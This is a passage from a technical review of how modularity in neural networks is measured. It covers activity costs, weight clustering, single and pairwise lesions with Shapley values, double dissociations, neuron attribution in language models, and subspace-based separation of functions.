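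Whittington and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation based on energy. They proved that if activities can't be negative and both activity and weights are costly, the cheapest representation can give each neuron a single variable. A small example shows why. Let a and b have mean zero and variance v, and let each range from −1 to 1. If each signal has its own neuron, the neurons need an offset of 1 to stay non-negative:

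h1 = a + 1  and  h2 = b + 1.

The total energy of the two neurons, measured as average squared activity, is 2v + 2. Mixing the signals as in section 1 gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The lowest value of the first is −√2, which occurs when both signals are −1, and the second has the same lowest value. Both neurons therefore need an offset of √2, which raises the total energy to 2v + 4. Rotation doesn't change the total variance or the size of the readout weights, so the whole difference comes from the offsets.

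The offset depends only on the lowest value a neuron has to represent. Separate neurons therefore still have the lower cost for correlated signals if all four extreme combinations occasionally occur. If extremes never coincide, mixed neurons can have the lower cost. Suppose |a| + |b| is never more than 1, although each signal still ranges from −1 to 1. The mixed neurons then need an offset of only 1/√2, and their cost is 2v + 1, compared with 2v + 2 for separate neurons. This happens even if a and b are uncorrelated. Dorrell and colleagues (2024) derived the general condition for linear networks that reconstruct their inputs, and concluded that the joint range of the signals matters, rather than their independence.

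Tanh neurons can be negative and need no offset, so all rotations in the example require the same amount of activity, which fits the lack of groups in tanh networks. The rectified tanh results are harder to explain, because those neurons can't be negative either, but most of the networks had only two groups. Penalizing activity also had little effect on the number of groups, although the theory depends on a penalty on activity. The comparison between activation functions is imperfect, because none of the simple recurrent networks with either tanh function learned all 20 tasks, and the results for those functions come from a more complicated architecture. The New York team didn't explain why the activation functions gave different results.

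### Looking for groups in the weights

Weights offer a way to look for groups without choosing tasks or recording activity. Filan and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as connection strengths. A network is clusterable if one can divide this graph into groups with strong internal and weak external connections. The normalized cut measures this as

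Ncut = Σ cut(G) / vol(G),

where the sum runs over the groups, cut(G) is the total strength of the connections that leave group G, and vol(G) adds up the connection strengths of all neurons in G, which counts internal connections twice. Lower values mean clearer groups.

For example, a network might pass two signals, a and b, through two neurons and then read them out. If each signal has its own neuron, no connection links the two routes, so the normalized cut is 0. If the neurons mix the signals as in section 1, every connection has the same absolute strength. The best division into two groups then cuts half of each group's total strength, so the normalized cut is 1.

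The modularity score, a common alternative, is the fraction of total connection strength that lies inside groups minus the fraction expected if neurons with the same total strengths were connected at random. It is 0.5 for the separate routes and 0 for the mixed ones. Both measures miss the separable signals in the mixed network because they use absolute values, which discard the minus sign in h2 = (a − b)/√2 that lets the readout separate a from b.

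A low normalized cut also needs a baseline, because if a few weights are much larger than the rest, some divisions will look good by chance. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and compared the trained network with the shuffled ones. Trained networks were usually more clusterable than networks with random initial weights, and often more clusterable than shuffled networks. Training can therefore arrange weights into groups, but the score does not measure what the groups do.

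This method would probably miss the frequency groups in the addition network from section 3, because neurons with different frequencies connect to the same input numbers and the same candidate answers. The phases in each group are spread out, so the total absolute weight between a group and any one number is about the same for every number. Separating two equally strong groups would cut about half of every number's connections, as in the mixed network. One could find these groups from the weights by comparing how each neuron's weights vary across the numbers.

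### Separate wiring and separate functions

Groups of neurons can do the same things even when their wiring is strongly separated. Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks with predefined modules and varied how strongly the modules were connected. In general, the modules specialized reliably only when the separation was extreme. Specialization also required an environment with separable features, and was more likely when the network had few resources. A module with enough neurons and access to all the relevant information can learn both functions.

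Penalties that encourage clusters in the weights have the same problem. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, report that such a penalty lowers accuracy and that the clusters do not acquire meaningful roles. Filan and colleagues found little loss of accuracy with their methods for promoting clusters in simple networks, so how much accuracy falls may depend on the penalty. The lack of roles is less surprising, because the penalty rewards weak connections between groups but not differences in what the groups compute.

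Rossigneux and Haroun instead reward a layer for using different blocks of neurons for different images. They measure each block's response to an image by the length of its activation vector, keep only the block with the strongest response, and set the others to zero. They also use the responses to compute a probability for each block. An added training term favors probabilities that are concentrated on one block for each image but spread evenly across blocks when averaged over many images. With four blocks, the ideal is a probability of 1 for a single block on each image and an average probability of one quarter for every block.

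This term does not use the images' labels, yet on a set of 100 image classes, classes from the same broad category went to the same block about three times as often as chance would predict. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. The researchers also trained a version in which all blocks stayed active. Its blocks specialized too, but they depended on one another and did not work well alone. Selective responses are therefore not enough to show that a group of neurons can work independently.

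Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, force a separation in another way. They choose subgroups of neurons in a recurrent network and train the network to perform a task while keeping the mutual information between the subgroups low. One task is to remember two independent bits, each +1 or −1, and the other is to separate two mixed chaotic signals.

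The penalty favours separate storage in the memory task, because two neurons that mix independent ±1 signals equally share one bit of information (section 2), while two neurons that each carry a different signal share none. With Gaussian signals of equal variance, the penalty would favour neither arrangement.

Mutual information is hard to compute for large groups, so Tomoda's team estimates it with a second network, T, which assigns a score to a pair of activity patterns, one from each subgroup. The estimate is the average score for patterns that occurred together, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(T) for patterns paired at random. Training T to maximize this difference brings the estimate close to the true mutual information. With unlimited data, the estimate can't exceed the true value, but it can fall short if T misses a dependence, so a low estimate is weaker evidence of independence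 than it appears.

The networks performed well and developed clear groups in their activity, but only moderately clear groups in their weights. Tomoda and colleagues also found that the groups appeared in the correlations between neurons earlier in training than in the weights. Early in training, a search of the weights alone could therefore miss groups that are already visible in the activity.

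## Removing neurons one at a time, in pairs and in groups

To find out what a network would lose without certain neurons, researchers remove them and measure how much worse the network performs. Neuroscientists call such a removal a lesion. Similar tuning or strong connections can suggest that neurons belong together, but they don't show how much the network depends on them. The simplest experiment removes one neuron at a time. Removing two at once also shows whether the effect of losing one depends on the other.

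### What a pair of removals measures

Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the parts in the set S are intact, and let N be the set of all parts. The parts can be neurons or single connections. The interaction between parts i and j is

I(i, j) = v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both).

This equals the damage from removing i, plus the damage from removing j, minus the damage from removing both. It is zero when the damage from removing both equals the sum of the separate damages. The table shows four simple cases in which the intact network scores 1.

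| Relation between i and j | Without i | Without j | Without both | I(i, j) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either can replace the other | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| i suppresses harm that j would do | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction I(i, j) is the same whether two parts are both necessary or one part suppresses harm caused by the other, but the four performance values can be used to distinguish these mechanisms.

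For triplets, the formula starts with v(N), subtracts the values after the three single removals, adds the values after the three double removals, and subtracts the value after the triple removal. The result is the part of the triple removal's effect that the smaller removals don't predict.

### A function that small removals can't disturb

Suppose 101 identical neurons detect the same feature, and the network's output is 1 if at least 51 of them are active. When the feature is present, all 101 are active. Removing any one, two or three of them doesn't change the output, which becomes wrong only when at least 51 are removed.

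A complete study of this group would cover 101 single removals, 5,050 pairs and 166,650 triplets, and every measured effect would be zero, although the function depends entirely on these neurons. All interactions of up to 50 neurons are also zero. Measuring every pair was enough to detect the thinly spread signal in section 2, which was invisible in one pair, but here even measuring every pair and triplet would detect nothing. Searching for the right group by trial and error is hopeless, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10⁸⁶ groups of 51.

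The threshold hides the effect of these removals. If we counted the active neurons instead of measuring the final output, every removal would lower the count by one. Accuracy has the same kind of threshold. In the addition network from section 3, removing a neuron can shrink the correct answer's lead over the other answers without changing any answer, so it is better to measure the lead.

Activity statistics can also help. The 101 neurons have identical activations, so an experimenter could use a table of correlations to find the group and then remove all 101 together.

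In language models, the remaining parts can also change what they do after a removal. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from a language model and found that a later layer compensated for some of the loss. They observed this even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. A small drop in performance after a removal can therefore mean either that the removed part did little or that another part took over. Removing both parts together can distinguish these explanations if researchers know which part is the backup.

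### Lesions of every transistor on a chip

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a removal that has an effect. Jonas and Kording, whose study of correlations on a processor appeared in section 4, also disabled each of the processor's 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it permanently on. Each time, they checked whether the processor could draw the first frame of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

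Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* would be a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

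The chip has no transistors specialized for a particular game. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program may use, and Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialization "grossly misleading". Removing a transistor can make just one game fail because only that game uses a certain operation during startup. Another game that used the same operation would fail too. If removing one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and removing another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two results even form a double dissociation.

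Whether a transistor counts as a module in the sense of section 1 therefore depends on which functions we test. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, because researchers could then have used the damage to find the circuit for that operation.

### A neuron that looked irrelevant

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) give the most detailed comparison of single and multiple removals in neural networks. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates and recombines networks and keeps the best, to produce a 19-neuron network that plays *Space Invaders*. The network had 12 inputs, six outputs (one for each possible action) and 51 connections. The inputs were a compressed description of two successive frames, since a single frame doesn't show which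 way a laser beam is moving.

The network was a weak player but had learned something about the game. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human. When Fakhar and Hilgetag shuffled its connection weights, the score fell to 129.

They first removed each neuron separately and played thousands of games after each removal. Removing input −1 or input −9 did the most damage, while removing neuron 0, an output, made almost no difference. They then cut each connection separately. The most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself, although they had expected the most important connections to belong to the two important inputs.

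That result seems contradictory. The network played normally without neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including the one to itself, but cutting only that self-connection ruined its play.

Neuron 0 stands for "no action", and input −4 drives it strongly. Neuron 0 also inhibits itself through a self-connection, which usually keeps its output below those for other actions. Without the self-connection, input −4 pushes neuron 0's output above the others, so the player stands still too often and loses. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well restores normal play, because nothing then drives neuron 0 strongly.

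*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case in animals, the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex impairs vision and a second lesion, in a deeper structure on the other side of the brain, partly restores it. One proposed explanation is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. In the *Space Invaders* network, a few fixed connections produce this kind of effect without healing or relearning.

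### Averaging over damaged networks

Fakhar and Hilgetag found the second connection with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Put all the parts in a random order and add them to an empty network one by one. Each part changes the performance by

v(S and i) − v(S),

where S contains the parts added before i. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders. The values of all parts add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the empty one.

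A simplified version of the two connections shows why this differs from single removals. Let L be the self-connection and P the connection from input −4. Let the performance be 0 if P is present without L, and 1 in the three other cases. If L is added first, neither connection changes the performance. If P is added first, it lowers the performance by 1, and adding L restores it. The average is +1/2 for L and −1/2 for P. Single removals from the intact network would show that L matters but would miss P, because L suppresses P's effect whenever both are present.

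The measured values had the same pattern. The self-connection had the highest Shapley value of any connection. The connection from input −4 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference. Neuron 0, which had looked irrelevant, ranked first among the neurons.

The two connections explain the ranking of connections better than the ranking of neurons, because removing neuron 0 always removes both. Removing both should be harmless, whatever else is missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the neuron's high rank to its self-connection, but something else must also contribute.

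They also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations among neurons. The removals that changed the correlations most also tended to hurt performance most. But the changes in correlation had no relation to the Shapley values. Both measures missed what the Shapley values captured, so their agreement does not confirm that single removals identify the important neurons.

### Why pairs worked here

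A Shapley value still describes one part at a time. To find out which parts depend on each other, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated the interaction for all 1,275 pairs of connections, averaged over many backgrounds. For a background S that contains neither i nor j, the interaction is

v(S and both) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S).

This is the formula from the start of the section, applied to a network that may already have lost other parts. The strongest positive interaction in the pairwise analysis was between neuron 0's self-connection and its connection from input −4, which revealed the mechanism.

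The analysis succeeded partly because the mechanism had only two connections, so a single entry in the table could capture it. The analysis also removed connections rather than neurons. Removing pairs of neurons could not have cut the self-connection while leaving neuron 0 connected to input −4.

Averaging over backgrounds makes the method more robust. Suppose three inputs, instead of one, were each strong enough to overactivate neuron 0. Cutting the self-connection and one of the inputs would not restore play, because the other two would still drive the neuron, so the interaction in the intact network would be zero. But in a third of random orders, neither of the other two inputs comes before this pair. The interaction is 1 in those orders and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1/3 and the pair remains detectable.

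Pair analysis of the majority vote fails even with averaging. The Shapley values show that all the neurons matter. Whatever order the neurons are added in, exactly one is the 51st and changes the output, so each has a value of 1/101. But the average interaction of every pair is exactly zero. If 49 other neurons are present, both members of the pair are needed to reach 51, and the interaction is +1. If 50 are present, either member is enough, and the interaction is −1. These two cases are equally common, so they cancel.

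The majority vote therefore differs from the *Space Invaders* network in more than size. In the *Space Invaders* network, one pair's interaction stood out, while many others were tiny. Every pair in the majority vote has the same interaction, and its sign depends on how many other neurons are present.

### The cost of trying every combination

Nineteen neurons can be removed in 524,288 different combinations, and a fast computer could test them all. The 51 connections can be removed in more than 2 × 10¹⁵, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. This still required testing about 70,000 different combinations. For the pairwise interactions, they used only 100 orders per element and considered only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cutoff was arbitrary and affected how many restorative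 pairs they found.

Unlike researchers who work with artificial networks, stroke researchers can't choose which combinations of regions to test. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations, but they had only 77 patients with damage on the left and 72 with damage on the right. They therefore trained a statistical model to predict scores for the missing combinations. The estimated contribution of each region depended heavily on how they prepared the data. When they trained a linear model on graded damage, its ranking of the regions had a correlation of −0.21 on the left and −0.05 on the right with the ranking they got by classifying each region as damaged or intact.

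The average also gives much weight to badly damaged networks, because in a random order a part is as likely to join a nearly empty network as a nearly complete one. A Shapley value can therefore reflect conditions that never occur when the network is working. For example, the connection from input −4 is harmful on average but harmless in the intact network. Which of these facts matters depends on whether one wants to explain the network's normal behavior or how its parts affect one another.

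Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, extended the method to contributions that change over time. In a network trained to continue a chaotic signal, one neuron's activity barely fluctuated, but it contributed considerably to the output because later operations amplified its activity. Activity level is therefore an unreliable way to choose which neurons to remove. Removing one neuron may also have little effect even when its group matters. The paper compares this to an orchestra, where the other players can cover for one missing string player but not for the whole string section.

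### Double dissociations without modules

Section 1 presented a double dissociation as stronger evidence than a single deficit. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, David Plaut (1995) challenged the further inference that a double dissociation implies separate modules.

Plaut damaged a network that had learned to connect written words with their meanings. One set of connections produced an approximate meaning from the spelling, and another cleaned it up into the exact meaning. Damage to the first set impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more. The network used both sets for every word, but it relied more on the clean-up connections for concrete words, which had richer meanings. The two kinds of damage could therefore have opposite effects even though the network had no separate parts for abstract and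 concrete words.

One could reply that the damaged parts did have different functions. The double dissociation revealed a real division in the network, but "abstract" and "concrete" were the wrong names for it. The same problem arises with the transistors. A double dissociation can show that two parts differ without showing that either computes the function tested.

Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett raised a different objection in *Why double dissociations don't mean much* (1998). They damaged copies of a single network at random and found double dissociations among the extreme cases. A neuropsychologist who publishes only the most striking cases could be selecting from the same kind of variation.

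A rough calculation shows that this is likely in small layers but not in large ones. Suppose two functions each depend on all the neurons in a layer, and each neuron's importance varies independently for the two functions, with a standard deviation equal to its average. Removing a random quarter of the neurons then reduces each function by 25% on average. In a layer of 20 neurons, the two losses differ by more than 25 percentage points in about 7% of cases, half in each direction, so a hundred random lesions would provide several examples for each side of a double dissociation. In a layer of 2,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the difference is only 1.4 percentage points, and a difference of more than 25 points would practically never occur.

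John Bullinaria and Nick Chater (1995) made this reply with trained networks in *Connectionist Modelling*. They found that double dissociations in small networks could be artefacts of scale, and that larger distributed networks produced only single dissociations. Chance is also easier to rule out in artificial networks than in patients, because researchers can choose the neurons before measuring the damage, report every removal, and repeat the experiment on networks with different initial weights.

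Even with a larger sample, a double dissociation can make a part appear to perform a function when it only suppresses interference from another part, because the parts are still removed separately. In the *Space Invaders* network, cutting the self-connection of neuron 0 stops the network from playing, but the network can play without that connection. Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, one can infer the parts' contributions correctly only from all combinations of intact and damaged parts.

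### Four domains in six language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test for double dissociations between groups of neurons. They selected 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six open language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

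Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, Han and colleagues computed a score:

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope.

The slope measures how much a small change in the activation would increase the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two problems and the output is sensitive to that activation. The method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing each neuron's activation without running a separate experiment for each of more than a million neurons.

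For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either set. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains without using the domain labels.

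To check that these neurons matter, they disturbed the neurons selected for one task while the model performed another, replacing each activation with its value on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. The pattern appeared in all six models. Disturbing language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 on tasks from other domains. For physical-reasoning neurons, the corresponding drops were 16.0 and 4.1 points.

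These experiments answer the objection about chance well. Han and colleagues selected the neurons on one task, tested them on others, and reported all 2,070 combinations. But the average within-domain drop of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations, and where the average drop was 32.0 points. If the four domains count equally, the average within-domain drop is 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the drop was 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

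Tasks from one domain also resemble each other in wording, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but failed at the three kinds of reasoning, usually because it preferred the same answer to both problems in a pair. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The texts and the scoring method alone therefore do not produce all four groups.

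However, GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller, and a larger model may be better at recognizing a topic or an answer format, as well as at reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples. The scores came from the last position before the answer, where neurons that promote a type of answer, such as a number, could be important to many tasks in a domain. Han and colleagues compared the overlap with several measures of prompt similarity, and tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than that similarity predicted. The excess was smallest when they measured similarity with a model designed to compare the meanings of sentences. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the overlap reflects shared reasoning.

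### What the top 0.1% leaves open

Domains look much less separate when one includes more neurons. The next table gives the results for four cutoffs. The overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy drops, in percentage points, are for one of them, Qwen2.5-32B. The random-sets column gives the overlap expected if each task's neurons were a random sample from the whole model.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets | Drop within domains | Drop across domains |
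| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

At the 5% cutoff, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. The two overlaps inevitably converge somewhat as the sets grow, but the damage also becomes less specific. Disturbing 5% of the neurons lowers performance in other domains by 16.6 points, almost as much as disturbing 0.1% lowers it in the neurons' own domain.

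Even at the 0.1% cutoff, the domains are not fully separate. Their overlap of 3.0% is about 60 times what random sets would have, though part of this may arise because the important neurons of all domains are concentrated in the same layers. Tasks within a domain also differ, since an overlap of 12.9% means that two of them share only about 23% of their selected neurons.

Selecting only the neurons most important to a task can also make a distributed computation look specialized. Suppose every task uses every neuron in a layer, and the importance of neurons follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The top 0.1% of neurons for one task would then contribute about 0.8% of the work on that task. If importance on a second task were unrelated, the same neurons would contribute only about 0.1% of the work on it, so removing them would harm the first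 task about eight times as much as the second.

Han and colleagues rule out the simplest version of this explanation by never testing neurons on the task used to select them. But their results would also fit a network in which every task uses nearly every neuron, and ranking neurons by importance gives similar results for tasks from the same domain. In such a network, the highest-ranked neurons can be specific to a domain even though lower-ranked neurons together do most of the computation.

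The amount of damage also depends on how the neurons are removed. Replacing an activation with its value on the alternative problem gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, while replacing it with an average value only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the first method lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points and the second by 8.0. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 1.8 points. Both methods did more damage within the domain than outside it. But the model could do most of its physical reasoning without information from the neurons that had seemed most important for it.

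Redundancy could explain that, and attribution patching would tend to overlook redundant neurons. In the majority vote, a small change to any one neuron has no effect on the output, so the slope is zero and all 101 neurons score zero. The method selects neurons by scoring them one at a time, even though the experimenter later disturbs them as a group. A function could therefore involve a small set of neurons that matter individually and a much larger set whose members can replace one another.

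Han and colleagues argue that modules emerge because separate neurons prevent different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other. They point out that training didn't penalize active neurons, so specialization can't require the energy costs that may encourage it in brains. But functions can also avoid interference by using different directions in the same neurons, as in the two-neuron layer of section 1.

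## Looking for separate functions in subspaces rather than neurons

To test whether functions use different directions in the same neurons, researchers first have to search for those directions, and a flexible search might find a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues developed a search method and applied it to recurrent networks, image classifiers and language models.

### Permutations, rotations and invertible maps

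The method multiplies a layer's activation vector h by a square matrix Q, which gives new coordinates z = Qh, and divides these into three blocks. Block A should contain the information that function A uses, and block B the information that function B uses. The third, residual block can hold information that both functions use or that neither uses. To remove function A, one sets block A to zero and transforms back with Q⁻¹.

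Saha and colleagues compare three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- A rotation makes the blocks perpendicular subspaces, each of which may involve every neuron.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the space, so the blocks need not be perpendicular.

Every permutation is a rotation (if mirror flips count as rotations), and every rotation is an invertible map. If a rotation separates the functions but no permutation does, the functions lie in separate subspaces but share neurons.

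Invertible maps are useful when signals enter a layer along directions that are not perpendicular. If two signals a and b have directions 60 degrees apart, removing one also removes part of the other, as with the overlapping features in section 1. No rotation prevents this, but an invertible map can give each signal its own coordinate. Setting a's coordinate to zero and mapping back then leaves b unchanged.

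This flexibility needs a limit, because two directions can be so close that a little noise hides the difference between them. Saha and colleagues therefore penalise a high condition number, the map's largest stretch in any direction divided by its smallest. For two directions of equal length, the map that separates them has a condition number of 1 at 90 degrees, 1.7 at 60 degrees and 11 at 10 degrees.

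### Training the map and measuring the damage

For recurrent networks, training adjusts Q and two linear readouts while the network stays fixed. One readout has to produce the answers to task A from block A alone, and the other the answers to task B from block B. This objective allows block A to also contain the information used for task B. The researchers therefore test whether the tasks are separable with a removal experiment, in which they set a block to zero at every time step while the network performs new trials.

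They score the result with a double-dissociation index. Each removal causes a drop in accuracy on its target task and a side effect on the other task. The index is

(smaller of the two target drops) − (larger of the two side effects),

or zero if this is negative. The next table shows results for ten tanh networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The maps are invertible.

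| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Subtracting the larger side effect (3.6 percentage points) from the smaller target drop (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so removals that reduced each task to guessing without any side effects would score only 0.37. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 of the 256 dimensions.

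Removing the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. The motion and colour subspaces therefore contain what is specific to each judgement, but some of what both judgements need lies outside them.

In the same networks, finding a direction that carried information was not enough to identify a separate function. Regression identified one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77) and another that did so for colour (0.76). The two were almost perpendicular, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks evidently had the information in other directions too, and the separation between motion and colour appeared only when the researchers removed subspaces of around 15 dimensions.

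### Networks without specialized neurons

The recurrent networks in Section 5 learned many tasks, and they formed groups of neurons when their activation function was softplus but mostly not when it was tanh. Saha and colleagues trained new networks of both kinds on 11 such tasks. They then tried to separate two tasks, one that requires responding away from a stimulus and one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

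| Parts removed | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons selected by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a learned permutation reached an index of only 0.08, little better than selecting neurons by their tuning. About 30% of the tanh neurons varied mainly in one of the two tasks, but removing the most selective ones impaired the other task so much that the index stayed at zero.

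A response within 36 degrees of the target counts as correct in these tasks, so a random direction is correct a fifth of the time. Intact networks were more than 95% accurate, so reducing both tasks to guessing without side effects would give an index of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. By this standard, the separation is almost complete in softplus networks and substantial but partial in tanh networks. The softplus networks scored slightly lower with invertible maps than with rotations. Since every rotation is an invertible map, the search evidently doesn't always find the best map, and small differences between scores mean little.

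The index of 0.47 could also be too high, because it is the highest among all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits that the researchers tried. But choosing the best setting in the same way for two other pairs of tasks, in which the tasks overlap, gave no more than 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh. One of these pairs, for example, consists of comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Choosing the best setting therefore can't account for 0.47 by itself, though one successful pair of tasks is limited evidence about tanh networks in general.

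Overlapping tasks can have separable parts and still have a low index. The delayed comparison needs everything the immediate one needs, plus memory. Removing the memory could harm only the delayed task, but any removal that harmed the immediate task would harm the delayed one too. The index would therefore be zero even if memory had its own subspace.

### Parts that several tasks share

An earlier study, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, suggests that the separable parts are dynamical motifs. Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo looked for fixed points, which are states where a recurrent network's activity stops changing as long as its input stays constant. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern in how the activity moves around such points. For example, a network can store a category by settling at one of two points, or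 a direction by settling somewhere on a ring of points.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share a motif by changing the input that signals the task from one task's value to the other's in small steps and tracking the fixed points. For two tasks that require remembering a direction, the ring persisted at every step. For a delayed response away from a stimulus and an immediate response toward it, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place, which suggests two separate motifs, although a different path between the two inputs might still have connected them. Networks shared motifs even when they had several times more neurons and no noise, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the sharing.

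In softplus networks, groups of neurons implement the motifs. Silencing one group harmed only tasks with a delayed response, and in those tasks it displaced the fixed points during the response but not during the stimulus. In tanh networks, the same periods of different tasks also made similar sets of neurons vary, but there were no matching groups of neurons. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that the clusters were present but "not aligned to unit axes". Their evidence for this in tanh networks came from tuning, and removal experiments by Saha and colleagues now add causal support for one pair of tasks.

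If the network's parts are motifs, whole tasks are too coarse a unit when searching for separate subspaces. Two tasks can share a memory motif but differ in how they respond, so a search that tries to give each task its own subspace will fail. Searching for a memory subspace and a comparison subspace might succeed in the same network.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

The image and language models had no list of tasks, so Saha and colleagues used pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. They applied the styles of 800 artworks to 800 photographs, which gave 640,000 images. They then trained Q so that images made from the same photograph lie close together in the content block and images in the same style lie close together in the style block.

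The test used 100 new scenes in 100 new styles, so each image had 99 others with the same style. For each image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace and measured what share had the same style. Style selectivity is this share divided by the share measured the same way in the content subspace, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. Content selectivity is calculated the same way, with style and content swapped.

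For language models, the pairs were either paraphrases or sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. The score is the fraction by which retrieval gets worse when one uses the wrong subspace, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows results for Swin-Base, an image classifier, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Transformation | Style selectivity (images) | Content selectivity (images) | Syntax score (language) | Meaning score (language) |
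| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most other image classifiers gave similar results. ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, were the exception. In ResNet-50, style selectivity was 1.3 with a permutation and 1.2 with an invertible map. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets represent style in a form that linear maps can't easily separate. In the language model Pythia 410M, permutations partly separated syntax (score 0.33) from meaning (0.16).

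Shared wording may explain some of the language result. Paraphrases often repeat words from the original, so a subspace that tracked only vocabulary would do well on meaning. Sentences with matching syntax share few words at the same positions, which makes the syntax result more impressive, although the published examples repeat function words such as "through" and "when".

A more serious limitation is that nobody removed these subspaces and measured the effect on the models' behaviour. Retrieval shows which information a subspace contains, but in the motion and colour networks a direction could contain information and still be removed without affecting behaviour. Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge texture.

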